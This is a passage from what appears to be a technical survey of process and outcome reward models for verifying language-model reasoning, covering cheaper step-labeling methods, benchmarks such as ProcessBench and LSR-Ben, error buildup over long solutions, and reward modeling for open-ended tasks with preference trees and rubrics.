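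In that test, the filter reduced the amount of training data but not the cost of labeling, because it has to compare both kinds of label. Someone with a good judge could have skipped the rollouts and got a similar PRM. The approach was more useful at a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues filtered three million samples down to 1.5 million and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 56.5 from human labels and also above the judge's own score of 61.2. Each human label was therefore more useful than an automatic one, but a large enough set of filtered automatic labels produced a better PRM.

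### Cleaner labels and cheaper ones in 2026

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tries to make better use of rollout labels in two stages. In the first, a language model discounts rollouts that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled. This can't help with correct steps whose rollouts all fail, because a failed rollout doesn't show whether the error was in that step or came after it.

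The second stage handles those with the PRM. After a first round of training, the PRM scores its own training data. Wherever its score differs from the label by more than a set limit, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. This happens three times, with limits of 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. If a correct step is labeled 0 but resembles thousands of steps labeled 1, the PRM will probably score it highly, and its label will move towards 1.

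The average score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. Zhang and colleagues got about the same final score by training a similar base model on human labels, while this method used none. When the PRM chose among eight solutions, its accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a majority vote got 75.8%.

The labels were still poor after the first stage, matching human labels on 67% to 71% of steps, depending on the models involved. The second stage can average out random errors, but it may reinforce consistent ones. If rollouts nearly always fail on some type of hard problem, the PRM will learn to give low scores to correct steps there, and its scores will then match the incorrect labels.

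Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, concentrate on cost and do away with most or all of the rollouts. Their method, called CPMI, asks how much a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer, compared with several wrong ones. A model can calculate the probability of a given answer by reading it, without generating any text. For a right answer A and wrong answers B₁ to B_M, the score of a step is

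score = log [ p(A | with step) / p(A | without step) ] − average over m of log [ p(Bₘ | with step) / p(Bₘ | without step) ]

Take the equation 3(x − 2) + 4 = 19 again, with the right answer 7 and a single wrong answer, 29/3. Suppose the model initially gives 7 a probability of 0.20 and 29/3 a probability of 0.10. With invented figures for what happens next:

| Next line | Probability of 7 | Probability of 29/3 | Score |
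|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 2 = 19 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.02 | log 3 − log 0.2 = +2.71 |
| 3x − 10 = 19 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.40 | log 0.25 − log 4 = −2.77 |
| A restatement of the problem | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The wrong answers were essential. When Lee and colleagues used only the right answer, the PRM ranked a correct step above a wrong one 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they also used the wrong answers, it did so 76.5% of the time. A step can make the right answer more likely by making every answer more likely, for instance because the text now looks closer to a conclusion. Comparing the right answer with wrong ones removes that effect.

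They labeled the same solutions in four ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on each set. Time and generated text are relative to ordinary rollouts:

| Labels | Time | Generated text | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts after each step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.7 |
| Value plus progress, from rollouts | 1.17 | 2.38 | 36.6 |
| CPMI | 0.16 | 0.02 | 34.6 |
| CPMI, with rollouts for the first step | 0.30 | 0.18 | 36.8 |

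The last version exists because CPMI is unreliable early in a solution, when the model has little idea of the answer. CPMI cut labeling time by 84% and generated text by 98%, and it still gave a better PRM than ordinary rollouts did. But all four PRMs were weak. They scored far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, although differences in the base model and the amount of data account for some of that gap. Lee and colleagues tested their PRMs on finding errors and choosing solutions, but not as a reward for training.

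CPMI labels also estimate progress rather than correctness, and they take little compute to produce. The restatement in the example scores zero although it is true. Like progress, the score depends on the model used to estimate it.

### Where labels are still expensive

Step labels in mathematics are now cheap wherever the answer is known. Rollouts, binary search, the consensus filter and CPMI all use that answer, as does selecting convincing wrong solutions for human labelers. Luo and colleagues say their method would need adapting for open-ended tasks. A legal memo or a treatment plan has no final answer to check against a key, so rollouts from a partial draft can't be counted as correct or incorrect.

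One way around this is to create the errors. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues define what counts as a step in a doctor's note, then insert realistic errors that clinicians helped design. Because they know where each error is, they don't have to pay someone to find it, and designing the errors costs far less than having experts read every note. But a PRM trained this way learns the kinds of mistakes its designers thought of, which may differ from those a language model makes on its own.

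An LLM judge is the obvious source of cheap labels outside mathematics because it needs no answer key. But without a key, only experts can establish whether the judge is right, and paying for their time makes these fields expensive. Invented but plausible wages show the difference. A labeler who earns $20 an hour and takes 40 seconds per step costs about 22 cents a label, or about $180,000 for 800,000 labels. A specialist who earns $150 an hour and needs five minutes to check a step against a patient's records costs $12.50 a label, or $10 million for the same number.

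Checking a cheap source of labels takes far fewer expert labels than training a PRM on them. A sample of 400 independently chosen steps is enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often a judge agrees with experts. At the invented wage, two specialists could each label all 400 for $10,000 in total. Using two would show how often specialists agree with each other. If they agree as little as Uesato's annotators did about solutions with right answers, a judge's disagreement with one of them is only weak evidence that the judge is wrong. Such a study could also publish the time and pay per label, which are missing so far.

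Agreement alone wouldn't settle whether expert labels are worth buying, since Zhang and colleagues' filtered labels beat better ones because there were more of them. To find out, researchers would need to spend the same sum on expert labels and on automatic ones for outputs from the same model, train a PRM on each set, and test both PRMs on errors that a separate group of experts had located. Existing comparisons fix the number of solutions or the amount of computation, and none puts a price on the human labels.

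## How reliably verifiers find errors, in mathematics and outside it

Cheap step labels are useful only if a verifier trained on them finds real mistakes. The best verifiers now find most mistakes in mathematics but far fewer in science and logic. Verifiers that judge the whole solution have so far given the best results for choosing answers across many subjects.

### How researchers test verifiers

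ProcessBench is the standard test in mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models: 400 to grade-school problems, 1,000 to MATH problems and 2,000 to olympiad-level problems. Experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution, and a verifier must identify that exact step to get credit for that solution.

Fan and colleagues give an example that shows the task. The question asks for the value of 0 raised to the power 5^6431564, and a model answers in three steps:

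1. 5^6431564 is a huge positive integer.
2. Any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, so the value is 1.
3. The answer is 1.

Step 2 confuses the base with the exponent. Zero raised to a positive power is 0, so the verifier should flag step 2. It fails if it flags step 3 instead, even though the answer in step 3 is also wrong.

A verifier's F1 score falls well below its average accuracy when it does much better on sound solutions than on flawed ones, or the reverse. A verifier that passes 90% of sound solutions but locates the error in only 30% of flawed ones scores 2 × 90 × 30 / (90 + 30) = 45, while the plain average is 60.

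PRMBench tests verifiers on deliberately inserted errors. According to *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models insert errors of chosen types into mathematical solutions, and people check that each error fits its type. This shows which types of error a verifier misses. ProcessBench can't show that, but it uses errors that models made on their own.

Early PRMs did badly on ProcessBench. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, an 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on rollout labels scored 38.8 on grade-school problems and 16.9 on each of the two olympiad sets. By 2026, the small verifier trained with TIPS averaged 85.2, and Sun and colleagues measured 84.4 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted as a judge. Yet the highest score in either comparison is 87.9, from o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. The two papers used different prompts, but the test probably no longer separates the best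 verifiers well, since a 2024 model outscores much stronger successors.

### Why finding errors and choosing answers differ

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources showed that best-of-N can rank verifiers in a different order from error detection, which they attributed to trace errors. The distribution of a verifier's scores can have the same effect. Suppose one verifier scores every sound solution 0.45 and every flawed one 0.40. Best-of-N would always choose a sound solution when there is one, but a cutoff of 0.5 would reject everything and give an F1 of zero. Another verifier might catch 95% of flawed solutions and give the rest nearly perfect scores. Its error detection would be excellent, but at least one of 16 flawed solutions would get through 56% of the time, and best-of-N could then choose it over a sound solution.

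Before TIPS training, Fan and colleagues' instruct model was better than their thinking model at finding errors but worse at choosing among eight answers, where it scored 71.6% against 72.8%.

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed how a PRM learns from rollouts and how it uses its scores to choose solutions. With the same base model, the PRM's choices among 16 solutions improved by 3.4 points on average, while its F1 for judging individual steps fell from 61.5 to 61.0.

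Few benchmarks outside mathematics had step labels, so researchers there have mostly had to rely on best-of-N, which tests how well a verifier chooses among sampled answers.

### Four verifiers in fourteen subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the first controlled comparison of four kinds of verifier across many subjects: a discriminative ORM, a discriminative PRM, a generative ORM and a generative PRM, all trained from the same base model. The generative ORM gives one verdict on the whole solution, while the generative PRM checks each step in turn and stops at the first one it marks wrong.

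The verifiers for mathematics were trained on PRM800K's human labels. The discriminative PRM was better at choosing answers than the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had also found, and the smaller of two ORMs did worse than a majority vote. Both generative verifiers did better still, but there the ORM was slightly ahead of the PRM. Scoring steps therefore gave better results only among the discriminative verifiers, even though mathematics is the subject that suits it best.

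For other subjects, the team used MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with ten answer choices each in 14 fields, including law, health, history and engineering. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote about 84,000 training solutions to 5,750 questions. Each solution got its outcome label from the answer key and its step labels from a larger Llama model. The verifiers then chose among 16 solutions to each of 2,063 test questions, written by five different models:

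| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
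| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative ORM scored highest for every model, beating the next-best verifier by two to five points. The two discriminative verifiers were practically tied, so step labels gave no advantage over outcome labels. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which fits its results with fewer solutions per question better than its results in this table. With four solutions per question, it averaged 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM. With 16, it had caught up with both.

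The team also tested the same verifiers on three other sets of exam questions. The generative ORM did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones on MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams), where the generative ORM beat the generative PRM on one model's solutions and roughly matched it on another's. The medical and legal results cover only these two models because the team left out the others, which answered very poorly.

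The generative ORM took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either discriminative verifier, partly because it wrote ten separate checks and averaged their verdicts. Someone with limited compute might reasonably accept a loss of four points for a faster verifier.

### How errors build up with length

Lee and colleagues blame the PRMs' weaker results partly on long solutions. A PRM makes a separate judgment about each step, and one false alarm can sink a sound solution. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent. The chance that it passes a sound solution with T steps is then 0.98 multiplied by itself T times. The table also shows a false-alarm rate ten times lower:

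| Steps in a sound solution | Rejected at 2% per step | Rejected at 0.2% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

To accept a sound 100-step solution as often as a sound 10-step one, a PRM would need to wrongly reject correct steps about a tenth as often. But a PRM's mistakes are not independent. If it misreads a problem, it may reject many steps of the same solution, so rejections of sound solutions would grow more slowly with length than in the table. Best-of-N compares only solutions to the same problem, so length does the most harm when a long, sound solution competes with a short, flawed one.

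The paper proves a related result for PRMs that multiply their step scores. It compares the logarithm of that product with the logarithm of the true chance that the answer is right. On average, the squared difference between them is at least

(σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error on a single step. Errors on steps up to k apart can partly cancel, and ρ limits how much. With invented values of σ² = 0.04, k = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02T. The product is then typically off by a factor of at least 1.6 for 10 steps and 4.1 for 100. In a generative PRM, the randomness of the written checks adds to σ² and raises the bound. For ORMs, the paper derives an upper limit on the error that doesn't depend on length.

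The contrast with ORMs depends heavily on the assumptions. The proof assumes that an ORM's random error stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is, which is much of what the proof needs to show. A real ORM has to read the whole solution and could easily become less accurate as solutions get longer. The theorem also covers scores produced by multiplying step scores, whereas the discriminative PRM in the experiments used the lowest step score.

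The experiments partly support this. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by length, both PRMs got worse, relative to the ORMs, at predicting right answers as solutions grew longer. Across the 14 fields, the correlation between average solution length and a verifier's improvement over a majority vote was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the ORMs. Only the generative PRM's correlation is statistically significant, since with 14 fields the threshold is about 0.53 in either direction.

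### Reasoning that corrects itself

Longer solutions also give a model more chances to notice and fix a mistake, but PRMs of this kind penalize solutions that contain a corrected mistake. Their training labels stop at the first error, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong. At test time, the discriminative PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score, so a later correction can't raise the result. The generative PRM stops at the first error, so it doesn't evaluate the correction.

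To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues looked at the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which make up 15.3% of the total. Both PRMs were particularly poor at recognizing these answers as right. A larger base model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned the assumption in their labels more thoroughly.

An ORM might do well on these solutions by remembering the answers to well-known problems. The team tested this by replacing the steps before the final answer with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, so they were using the reasoning as well as the answer.

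Whether the PRMs' behavior counts as a failure depends on what they are for. This test measures how well they predict whether the final answer is correct, so a wrong step that is later corrected is no reason to reject a solution. But the 15.3% also includes solutions with uncorrected mistakes, such as two errors that cancel out, and someone who needs sound reasoning would want those rejected. Labels that count a correcting step as right, like those in *Beyond the First Error*, could help a PRM tell the two cases apart, but Lee and colleagues did not test them.

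### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

The other suspected cause is the step labels. Outside mathematics, the larger Llama model supplied them, and it was instructed to mark a step as bad if it was incorrect, hard to verify, off topic or likely to lead to a dead end. A PRM trained on such labels learns to score a mix of correctness, clarity and progress.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. The discriminative PRM got much worse at recognizing right answers, while the generative one held up well. Label noise could therefore explain why the discriminative PRM lost its lead outside mathematics, but the generative PRM's problems need another explanation.

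The paper finds one in the way it selected training examples. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the checks used to train both generative verifiers. The team kept a check for the ORM if its final verdict matched the outcome label. For the PRM, the verdict on every step up to the first error had to match that step's label, which is much harder for a long solution. If each verdict had an independent 95% chance of matching, 81% of four-step solutions would be kept but only 36% of 20-step solutions.

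In the actual data, 51% of checks survived for the ORM and 28% for the PRM. The filter shifted the PRM's training examples towards short solutions, so their lengths differed from those in the test by about three steps on average, compared with about half a step for the ORM. In engineering, where solutions are long, only 13.5% of the PRM's checks survived. The PRM also improved least over a majority vote in the fields where these lengths differed most.

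But fields with large gaps also tend to have long solutions, so that pattern can't separate the filter's effect from that of length. The team's attempts to fix the problem suggest that the filter was a minor cause. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the checks and reduced the gap in length from 3.1 steps to 2.0, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, while the generative ORM was 5.8 points ahead. Replacing about 60% of the step labels with labels from a Gemini model raised the generative PRM's accuracy by a similar amount and the discriminative PRM's by 1.0 points. Even the looser filter left a sizable gap, so the team could not test how a PRM would do with a full range of lengths.

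### Training on more than mathematics

VersaPRM, a discriminative PRM released in 2025, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Zeng and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Pro solutions from all 14 fields and reported that this training substantially improved answer selection across those fields. Lee and colleagues reused its training data and labeling method, so the data can't explain the different conclusions.

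Zeng and colleagues studied only discriminative PRMs and found that training in many fields helps. Lee and colleagues also trained ORMs on the same solutions and found that the ORMs gained just as much. Their other results agree with VersaPRM's. Both discriminative types did much worse when trained on one field at a time than when trained on all 14. The generative verifiers lost little, and in some cases improved, probably because they could draw on the base model's existing knowledge of the field. VersaPRM is therefore good evidence for training a PRM on varied fields, but it doesn't show that step labels are better than outcome labels.

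### Finding errors in logic and science

Sun and colleagues tested error detection directly with LSR-Ben, a benchmark of 3,595 solutions written by 15 language models, covering four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, they saw each other's reasons and could change their answers over two rounds. The team required at least two annotators to agree and discarded about 15% of the total, mostly for lack of agreement. Each annotator earned $2 per solution for about ten minutes' work, a price that is rarely published for labels of this kind.

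The scores, again F1, were far lower than in mathematics:

| Verifier | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 65.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 83.4 | 63.8 |

The prompted models in the table judged without long reasoning. With long reasoning, GPT-5.5's score on LSR-Ben rose to 58.9, but Gemini gained less than a point. The largest PRM roughly matched DeepSeek-V3.2 in mathematics but scored 18 points lower outside it. The gap was widest on abductive problems, which ask for the cause of a known result. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 71.4 on these and the PRM scored 8.5.

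Part of the drop from ProcessBench may be due to the length of the solutions rather than their subject. Solutions in LSR-Ben average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, and identifying the right step is harder when there are more to choose from. But length alone can't explain why PRMs' scores fell so much more than those of prompted models on the same solutions.

VersaPRM's broader training seems to have helped, since it came second among the PRMs on LSR-Ben despite a low score in mathematics. It scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM in biology (44.3 against 22.9) but lower in chemistry (22.4 against 32.5). Its training data may also have included some of LSR-Ben's science questions, because both come from MMLU-Pro.

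Missing knowledge is a likely weakness of PRMs trained on mathematics. When a solution relied on a false claim about the world, the four best PRMs reached that step and marked it correct 67% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the four best prompted models. A PRM can catch −6 + 4 = −10 by checking the line itself, but to catch a false claim about an enzyme it needs knowledge of biology. The prompted models, however, flagged correct steps too readily. GPT-5.5 did so before the real error in 42% of flawed solutions.

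A verifier can help choose an answer even where finding the faulty step is hard. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Logical Reasoning with Outcome Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling*, trained ORMs for deductive logic, where the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from given statements. To get extra training examples, they asked a language model to argue for wrong answers and kept the arguments that the same model then judged to be correct. The ORMs consistently beat majority voting on two of three benchmarks, and on one of those two they came close to the best result possible with the available solutions. The study did not include a PRM.

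### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier can also reject a flawed solution without correctly identifying the error. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five datasets covering medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts described the errors. They prompted models from 2024 and early 2025 to judge each solution and explain any error. Another model then compared each explanation with the expert's.

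| Task and judge | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Flaw correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: o3-mini | 100% | 78% | 66% |
| Medicine: GPT-4o | 98% | 48% | 30% |
| Medicine: one clinician | 92% | 44% | 34% |
| Graduate science: o3-mini | 55% | 96% | 62% |
| Graduate science: GPT-4o | 66% | 75% | 41% |

On graduate-level science problems, o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but it gave the wrong reason about a third of the time. It also rejected almost half of the sound solutions, yet it would have scored very well on a test that counted only rejected errors. Current models would probably do better, but LSR-Ben's results suggest that false alarms remain a problem.

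The team chose medical questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong, so the clinician's low score doesn't mean that doctors are poor judges in general. It does show how hard reliable labels are to get. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of two clinicians gave the answer in the key, and the team excluded those questions from the test.

Experts also disagreed about individual sentences. Two medical reviewers agreed on 80% of the sentences in arguments about surgery, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. For law, each pair of lawyers had a kappa between 0.51 and 0.53. These kappas are higher than the 0.34 that Uesato and colleagues' annotators reached on solutions with correct answers, but they are low enough that when a verifier disagrees with a label, it is often unclear which is wrong.

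Programming is the one field outside mathematics where results are often easy to check, because developers can run tests. Recchia and colleagues paired 648 competition problems with programs, about half of which worked and half of which had a subtle bug that tests had confirmed. Given only the problem and the program, o3-mini judged 97% of the programs correctly, close to the experts' 98%.

Tests can't check an explanation of why a program works or fails. GPT-4 wrote explanations for these programs, and annotators found flaws in half of those that reached the correct verdict. These flaws are the programming counterpart of trace errors. When the judges saw only flawed explanations with a correct verdict, o3-mini identified the flaw in 24% of cases and a human expert in 26%. Some of these flaws may be matters of opinion, since even experts rarely described the same one. The result shows that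 reasoning about code is hard to grade, but it doesn't measure how well a PRM would judge the steps of writing a program. Measuring that would require programs with expert labels on each design decision or edit.

### Verifiers that estimate their own reliability

A verifier that makes mistakes is easier to use if it also indicates which scores to trust. Li and colleagues built such a PRM, called BetaPRM. If 12 of 16 rollouts from a step succeed, another 16 might succeed only nine times, so a soft label of 0.75 is itself uncertain. BetaPRM therefore predicts a range of plausible success rates, with a mean μ and a concentration κ that is higher when the range is narrower. The uncertainty of a score, measured as a standard deviation, is

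σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

If μ is 0.75, a concentration of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.22, and a concentration of 74 gives 0.05. An ordinary PRM would output 0.75 in both cases. Training rewards BetaPRM for assigning high probability to the observed number of successes, so it penalizes a narrow range around the wrong value more than a wide one.

To choose among solutions, Li and colleagues averaged each one's step scores and subtracted a penalty for very uncertain steps. Across four benchmarks of mostly mathematical problems with images, this raised best-of-16 accuracy over an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. They also used the uncertainty to stop the search once the leading solution's pessimistic score was higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Until then, the policy continued from a doubtful point in one of the other solutions. This used 17%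 to 34% fewer tokens than generating all 16 solutions, with slightly higher accuracy.

BetaPRM's uncertainty estimate helps with random variation between rollouts, but if the rollout labels are consistently wrong, the model will learn the wrong score with high confidence. Its errors in law or medicine might well be of this kind, but no one has tested it in those fields.

### A comparison that would settle the question

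The evidence outside mathematics lacks a fair comparison of how well PRMs and ORMs detect human-labeled errors. Lee and colleagues compared the two fairly, but they used machine-made step labels and measured only whether verifiers recognized right answers. Sun and colleagues used human labels to measure error detection, but they tested existing PRMs trained on different data and no ORMs.

A decisive study would train all four kinds of verifier from one base model on the same solutions in fields such as law and medicine. Specialists would label every step, including those after an error, so that corrections count in a solution's favor. The researchers would repeat the training with machine-generated labels and give every verifier the same mix of solution lengths and the same amount of computation. They would then test how well each verifier chooses among answers and how well it identifies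 errors that other specialists had located.

If PRMs outperformed ORMs with specialist labels but not with machine-made ones, poor labels would be the main problem, and better ones might be worth their price. If PRMs only matched ORMs even with specialist labels and short solutions, neither label noise nor length could explain the result, and there would be little reason to pay for step labels just to choose answers. LSR-Ben already has human labels of the first error, but with about 400 solutions per field, it is better suited to testing verifiers than to training them.

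## Tasks with no answer to check

Even in law and medicine, most tests of verifiers have relied on an answer key. An essay, a piece of advice or a research report has none. One can put the case against using PRMs on such tasks as an argument with four premises:

1. Steps have no natural boundary.
2. A step's merit depends on what follows it.
3. Monte Carlo labels need an outcome that someone can check.
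4. Judges disagree where no fact settles the matter.

If all four premises hold, a PRM has no sound training data, because there is no clear unit to score and no trustworthy source of labels. The premises about boundaries and later steps extend objections that DeepSeek raised even for mathematics.

### A report with a sound outline and a weak source

Suppose a city council asks a language model whether to make the city's buses free. The model writes a sound outline for a report on ridership, car traffic and cost, then searches for evidence on each. For car traffic it finds only a weak source, a press release in which a group that campaigns for free buses says that traffic fell by 20% in another city. The model bases its traffic section on that figure and recommends free buses.

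It is unclear whether the mistake is the search, the sentence with the figure or the whole traffic section. The average score is 0.67 if each section is a step and one of three is bad, but 0.98 if each sentence is a step and only one of 40 is bad. Unclear boundaries do make step scores somewhat arbitrary, but not impossible, because developers can still pick a workable unit. A search is a separate action, Luo and colleagues cut solutions into pieces by length, and the survey by Zheng and colleagues lists a method that adjusts the size of steps to the model's confidence.

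Whether citing the press release is useful does depend on what comes next. If the next sentence said that the other city's own traffic counts showed no change, quoting the campaigners would be good reporting. But a press release alone can't establish the 20% figure, whatever follows. So a judge can assess whether the evidence supports a claim as soon as the model makes it, even if the claim's usefulness only becomes clear later. In training, the judge can also read the finished report before scoring any step. It has to guess how useful a claim will be only when it scores unfinished drafts during a search.

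The usual Monte Carlo labels don't work here, because there is no answer key for marking finished reports right or wrong. A judge could rate the reports instead, but the ratings would be noisy. Suppose using a weak source lowers a report's quality by 0.3 points out of ten, while ratings of reports that continue from the same point have a standard deviation of 1. With eight continuations from each of two alternative steps, the difference between the average ratings has a standard error of √(2/8), or 0.5, which is too large to detect the effect reliably. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take about 90 continuations from each step. More continuations also can't correct a bias in the judge, such as giving a press release as much weight as a traffic count.

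Judges disagree more about questions that are partly matters of taste, such as whether the report should put cost before ridership, than about facts, such as who published the press release. To avoid close calls when building its reward model for helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* had a language model compare each pair of responses four times, averaged the results, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. Many pairs of alternative steps, such as two reasonable outlines, would presumably score too close together to be kept.

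The four premises show that step scores would be expensive and partly arbitrary on this task, but a judge might still recognize a bad step when the fault is as obvious as relying on the press release.

### Judging the whole is hard too

Most of these difficulties also affect judges that score finished work. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper found that language models that check a response against a reference answer generalize poorly to open-ended and long-form writing. Yang and colleagues note that such tasks can have several valid outcomes, and that a judge's score is still a proxy for what people want.

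Rewards for whole responses can still change a model substantially. In the last stage of R1's training, which added preference-based rewards, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Both benchmarks use a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests, so some of the gain may reflect biases common to such judges. A PRM for open-ended tasks therefore has to work better than whole-response rewards, which are imperfect but already in use.

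### Preference trees

*OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives step labels without an answer key, using existing reward models that score whole responses. It samples 64 responses to each prompt, scores them and splits them into sentences. It then merges similar sentences that follow the same opening, which turns the responses into a tree. Each sentence's value is the average score of the responses that pass through it.

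Suppose two answers to the bus question open by saying that free buses raise ridership but cost money, and they score 3.0 and 2.0. Two others open with the 20% figure and score 1.5 and 0.5. The averages are 2.5 and 1.0. For general prompts, the method keeps a pair of sentences if their values differ by at least 1.0, so this pair would become a training example. The reward model then learns to score the better sentence higher, using the loss

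L = −log σ( r_better − r_worse )

where σ is the logistic function. If the two sentences get equal scores, the loss is 0.69, and if the better one scores 2 points higher, it falls to 0.13. This is the same averaging over shared openings that Sullivan and Koller found inside GRPO, except that OpenPRM also merges sentences that are similar but not identical.

The *OpenPRM* team compared step pairs directly with whole-response pairs by training the same reward model, InternRM, on each. The test was RewardBench, which asks a reward model to pick the better of two complete responses:

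| Version of InternRM | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 69.5 | 87.2 | 94.5 | 87.6 |
| Trained further on whole-response pairs | 87.7 | 84.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 89.6 |
| Trained further on step pairs | 98.0 | 81.6 | 89.5 | 95.1 | 91.1 |

Step pairs gave the higher average, but nearly all of the lead came from the easier chat questions, where the model was almost perfect before training and whole-response training made it worse. On hard chat and safety questions, whole-response pairs did better. (Another table in the paper lists the whole-response average as 88.4, which would make the lead larger.) With two other base models, step pairs led by 1.7 and 0.4 points. Step training also nearly removed the reward model's bias toward long responses, reducing the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.05.

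A second comparison used the finished PRM in two ways at about the same cost. It either chose among 16 complete responses or guided a beam search sentence by sentence:

| Model and test | One response | Best of 16 | Sentence-level search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo, AlpacaEval 2 | 45.0 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 76.5 | 80.7 | 75.6 |
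| Mistral-Nemo, IFEval | 64.2 | 69.5 | 63.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, a search that scored sentences during generation clearly beat choosing among complete responses. On IFEval, where a program can check whether a response follows instructions such as writing more than 800 words, the search did worse than taking a single response. One plausible reason is that a sentence can be good even if the response as a whole breaks an instruction. It is also unclear whether the search produced better answers on AlpacaEval 2 or only answers that the judge preferred.

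OpenPRM therefore gives reason to doubt that step labels need a checkable outcome, but its labels can only be as good as the reward models they come from. If those models fail to flag the press release, sentences that rely on it will get high values.

### Written criteria

Another approach makes the judge's standards explicit in a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A language model then checks each response against the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. A stronger language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer.

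One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Consider an invented response that applies the formula properly and recommends the full amount:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
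| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | no |
| Explains why the correction should be partial | 0.7 | no |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | no |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no |

The weighted score is 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38, so a dangerous recommendation still earns more than a third of the credit. Gunjal and colleagues compared this kind of sum with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, so breaking a judgment into parts does not guarantee a better reward. The reason may be that a single rating lets the judge treat a serious fault as decisive.

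They compared several ways of training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors' rubrics grade:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
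| Rating with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

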